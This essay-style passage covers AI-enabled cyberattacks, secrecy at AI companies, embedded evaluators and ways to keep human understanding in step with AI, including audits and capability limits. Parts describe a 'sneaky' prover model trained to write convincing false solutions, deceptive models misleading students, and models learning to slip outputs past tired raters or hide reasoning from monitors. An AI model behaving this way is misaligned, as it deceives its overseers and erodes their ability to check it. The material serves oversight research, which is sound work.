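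In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The companies also wrote that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their hope that a "defenders' window" could make the digital world much more secure. Some of the companies sell the AI they were recommending, but they were right about the attacks.

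On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, and AI was probably involved in many of the October breaches.

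The NCSC found that these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but their methods were familiar and they had not learned any superhuman secrets. The agency also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

That is a problem for both arguments about the spread of knowledge. Keeping new discoveries secret would not have stopped attackers who relied on old ones. But the defenders already had free access to the knowledge they needed, often for years. They lacked the time, money or inclination to use it, so teaching them something more advanced would have made little difference.

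The attacks are weaker evidence about cases where the insight really is new. If somebody published the December weaknesses in full, good security practice might not be enough, because that practice would include using the weak algorithms.

### Who should be told?

Kokotajlo thinks the greatest danger comes from secrecy inside the AI companies. In a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, he considers a company that uses AI to automate its own research and keeps its progress secret from the public. Only the few safety researchers in the project could look for signs that the AI was misaligned, and they would work under pressure and without outside criticism. The company's leaders, perhaps with a few officials, would hold enormous power that nobody else knew about.

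This does not commit him to publishing everything. In a 2024 Time article, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to disclose what their most advanced systems can do, what goals they are training them to have, and why they believe the systems are safe. Companies could do this without revealing any weapon designs. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI met part of the request by revealing that their unreleased models could find such weaknesses. They did so only after the NSA issued its warning and a newspaper named them.

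Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants AI companies to share their ideas. He argued in November 2025 that American AI companies were keeping their inventions secret and that this had stopped the free exchange between scientists. He pointed out that today's language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in a freely available paper in 2017. He thinks the United States will lose its lead to China unless its researchers publish more.

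Konwinski is probably right that openness speeds up research, but his argument is about who makes the next breakthrough. A country could make it first while its citizens understood less and less of what its machines were doing. If AI produces discoveries faster than people can absorb them, speeding up research widens that gap. Openness is more likely to reduce the power of AI companies than to close the gap, since a company can't easily dominate others with a method that everyone has.

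*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) takes a position between these. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found modern cryptography. She supports delaying the disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but not slowing the research. She argues that confidence in cryptography comes from decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the year's parallel discoveries support her argument.

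The best reason to restrict access to a dangerous discovery is that its owner can publish it later but can't make it secret again once it is published. However, this leaves the owner to decide when to publish, and the owner may benefit from keeping it secret.

A deadline would help. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Replacing much of the world's cryptography would take far longer, but the companies and the NSA could still have promised to name the algorithms by a certain date. They haven't, and because the companies are also keeping the timing of the discoveries secret, outsiders can't tell how long the names have been withheld.

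Another remedy is to give outside evaluators access while keeping the secrets confidential. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

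Assessors like these could help limit exclusive access within a company. Six people working in the building might notice that the chief executive has a model nobody else may use, or that somebody has switched off the logs. They are less likely to discover a secret loyalty, because its makers would hide it from employees too. At OpenAI, a plotter with enough influence might keep the relevant project outside the agreed scope.

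The publication limits matter most for the most dangerous knowledge. If an assessor had learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in the autumn, the company could have had good reason to keep them out of the published report. But readers can't tell whether a paragraph was blacked out to protect the public from criminals or to spare the company public scrutiny.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, so that no single group has exclusive use of them. Similarly, a company might have to show everything it redacts to a committee whose members come from rival parties, and the committee could publish the redacted text if enough members agreed. This would still be an inner circle, but its members would have reasons to watch one another that a president's five aides lack, because the aides all depend on the president for their jobs.

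The CIRG does a version of this for cryptography. Its members work for different employers in different countries, and in November they could tell the public how much the lattice results mattered because Anthropic had shown them the work two weeks earlier. In December, the two companies described their more serious discoveries but named no outside cryptographer who had examined them. When asked why the details were not public, Whitehouse said that was a question for the NSA.

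## What would it take to keep people's understanding in step with AI?

Telling more people about an AI's discovery does little good if they can't understand it. Some proposals would change the AI to make its work easier to follow. Others would test whether people understand the work, reward them for understanding it, or hold the AI back until they can.

### Rewarding answers that people can check

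Rewarding an AI only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

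Kirchner and colleagues then tried *prover–verifier training*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier, built with about a thousandth of the computing power, learns to predict which are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round fails in the next.

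In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it wrote that Shawna was five times as old as Aliya and correctly calculated from there that Shawna's father was 75, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as the original model's. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as that of the model trained purely for correctness. Researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

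Both provers in this training are the same model with different instructions, so a developer who used the helpful one would be using a model that had practised writing convincing falsehoods. The method also relied on known answers to every training problem, and nobody has a known answer to a question like how to reform pensions. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the method to work. If so, the method could fail when the gap between an AI and its overseers is largest.

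Later work suggests that developers might avoid the tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. A single model that had to do both jobs got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee used a small model from 2023 and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

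The translator also only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so its argument could have nothing to do with how the solver got there. This is harmless in mathematics, where an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. But an overseer couldn't use such a translation to learn why an AI had recommended a particular general for promotion.

Other work continues the checking after training ends. Amit and colleagues (2025) developed "self-proving" models. Each time such a model gives a result, it answers questions from a fixed checking program, as Zhang and colleagues explain. People have to write that program, so this approach also works best where they can say exactly what a correct answer is.

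Today's reasoning models are not reliably easy to learn from. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether two small models could finish a problem when given the opening part of the reasoning from each of 12 stronger open models. The more accurate models' reasoning tended to help less, although the correlation was weak (−0.39). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate. A capable model can therefore write reasoning that weaker models can use, though its developers may have to accept longer answers.

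### A model that teaches

People may be able to check an answer and still have to work out the underlying idea themselves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should help through *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model talks with a person over many turns, tracks what that person knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations, without being asked, that help the person understand the model.

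The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts could learn only from its moves. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then choose puzzles slightly too hard for that player to solve alone and answer questions about them. If people had no word for one of its ideas, it could introduce a new word.

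This proposal would be hard to test. Each conversation depends on what the student says, so researchers couldn't easily repeat a lesson or isolate the part that worked. A second language model could play the student in some tests, but it may have difficulty with different things than a person does.

Kim and colleagues concede that their method has a more serious weakness because it relies on the model to cooperate. A deceptive model might mislead its students or withhold information from them. For high-stakes safety work, they think researchers may do better to examine the model's internal workings directly. So agentic interpretability could help people learn chess or biology from an AI, but they would need other reasons to trust it.

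They do suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering parts of its network, somewhat as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model's explanation is that one component only handles dates, but switching that component off stops the model from flattering people, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control.

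### Skills that people stop practising

A good teacher can't help students much if they let AI do the exercises. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The developers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They were only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most for checking an AI's work. But the results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. The table shows the six patterns that Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes in its summary of the experiment.

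| How the developer used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

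The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher on average. These groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't test how much anyone would remember a month later.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns against concluding that AI is eroding skills across society. Records of AI use don't show what people could do without it, and the experiments that measure skill cover only narrow groups. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do and spent less time reviewing other people's changes. But they saw practically no difference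 in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents itself wears people down. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is to take over in an emergency. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Even experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed the tests.

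Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies train models on human feedback, so when tired people approve outputs carelessly, the next model can learn to produce whatever gets past them.

They recommend that interfaces make people stop and think at important moments, and that employers rotate overseers and give them ways to keep up their skills. The objection is that people buy agents to save time. A hospital that bought an agent to clear a backlog of referrals may not want one that pauses every ten minutes to check whether the doctor is paying attention.

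### Examining the people who build AI

An examiner can check whether people understand their work by questioning them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes doing this at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible, much as in a thesis defence. The meeting might last 90 minutes, and the people being questioned could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.

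Auditors would expect a different depth of understanding of different things:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, the way the software behaves, and the process that led to it.
- **Familiarity** with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** of what happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does. Here nobody would have to know more than the rest of the industry.

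For each important question, someone on the team would need a good answer, but no one person would have to know everything. If the team failed, it would have to pause development, and the company could not release anything that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company would also withdraw affected releases and suspend the unit's permission to release anything.

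A company would need to audit only a random sample of its projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. With five people in each meeting, 17 audits would take about 130 hours of the researchers' time, which is trivial for a large company. People would have to spend more time understanding their work well enough to pass.

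Bodkin and colleagues think this is urgent because AI now writes more code than people can review. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

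Reviewers may be working as hard as before and still falling behind. By a rough calculation, if people submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers make about 0.4 times as many comments on each line, the total number of comments has hardly changed. The share of changes that a person reviewed also stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI. That share fell most for accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automated tools, from about half in early 2024 to either below 30% or around 40% by 2026, depending on the count.

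Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say. Public projects may also differ from the secret work inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive and want the audits partly because automatic counts can't establish whether people understand.

No company has tried the audits yet. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it, just as embedded assessors may hesitate to criticise their hosts. A company racing its competitors also has reason to lower the pass mark. Staff might cram for the audits, though short notice and follow-up questions would make that harder.

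The third tier's limits matter most for opaque superhuman AI. A team could explain every decision it made in training a model and pass the audit, yet not know how the model predicts which companies will fail. If auditors demanded that knowledge too, every team would fail, because nobody has it. The audits can keep people in charge of how companies build AI, but they don't make the resulting AI less opaque.

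### Digesting what machines discover

Science usually gives the most credit to whoever gets a result first. Once machines produce proofs faster than people can read them, that credit rewards the work people least need to do. In 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao called on his field to value digesting proofs over being first. Digesting a proof means finding its main ideas, removing what it doesn't need and explaining it so that others can use it. AI can help with this work too. It shortened the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote much of the first long exposition.

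A young mathematician who spends two years explaining a machine's proof may still have no theorem to show a hiring committee. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want funders to pay for such work and universities to give credit for it. They also want researchers to be evaluated on a few selected works, partly for clarity, so that publishing many papers is less of an advantage.

They propose that science keep a record of what people understand. A paper that reports an AI's finding would state whether any human can explain why it is true, and later work that relied on the finding would have to say the same. For example, hundreds of theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI proved it and nobody could explain the proof, all of those theorems would carry a note that their foundation was verified but not understood. Authors could lie about their understanding, but a reviewer could expose them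 with a few questions, whereas it is much harder to discover whether somebody privately asked an AI for help.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can't learn as fast as machines can discover. They would have people start with the findings that would do the most harm if they were wrong, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect what people decide to pursue. Suppose machines produced 1,000 findings in a month and experts could absorb only 50. The experts could still understand every important finding if only 30 controlled something dangerous or supported many others. Heidari and Mohseni would label the findings that experts don't get to.

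But somebody has to pick the 30 findings before anyone understands them. A finding about reactor cooling may obviously matter, but it is harder to see that a minor result about friction will later matter to reactor cooling. If people ask an AI to choose, a misaligned AI could steer them away from the finding they most need to examine. Experts could reduce this risk by choosing some findings at random, as auditors would.

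Understanding takes time that could go to new discoveries, and in medicine the delay could lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use a treatment as soon as trials showed that it worked, while others studied why. They would also allow an exception for emergencies in which researchers have to proceed without human understanding. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically. The researchers would have to disclose the exception, and their results would get priority for later study. During a fast epidemic, though, a vote might take longer than the research.

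### Limiting the gap itself

The remaining option is to slow AI progress. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

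They took up Pachocki's suggestion to define the limit in terms of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would agree not to go below a certain number for now.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

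That last point matters for oversight. In OpenAI's research on monitoring, models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down, so a limit might lead a model to write down more of its reasoning. But more reinforcement learning could give the model greater control over what it writes, so overseers might have less reason to trust the additional text.

Perplexity also describes only the model, so it would stay the same if universities taught thousands of people to understand an AI's discoveries, even though the gap between people and the AI would shrink. Bodkin and colleagues point out that existing proposals for pacing AI set conditions on models, computing power or time, and none requires evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. Companies could combine limits on models with evidence of understanding, for example by agreeing not to train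 a larger model until nearly all of their teams had passed an audit.

Such a limit could delay many useful discoveries. If an AI can make 10 discoveries a month and people can absorb 4, keeping the two in step means postponing 6 of every 10, including any cures among them. If better teaching let people absorb 8 a month, the AI would have to postpone only 2.

A company that accepts this disadvantage alone may lose to one that doesn't, and the same worry applies to every proposal that slows work down. How serious it is depends on the length of the delay. Losing a tenth of a percentage point of a translator's accuracy won't decide a race, and neither will 130 hours of meetings. But if AI companies withhold their best models until people catch up, the delay could last for years. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best openly available models were only 4 to 7 months behind closed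 ones in hacking. If the leading companies stopped for longer than that, developers who hadn't agreed to stop could overtake them, and might not care whether anybody understood their models.

A leader in AI could spend a few months of its lead helping people to understand the technology without falling behind its rivals. A longer delay would need an agreement that covered those rivals and a way to check that they were keeping to it. Bodkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audits, which they think a legal requirement on all competing companies would protect best.
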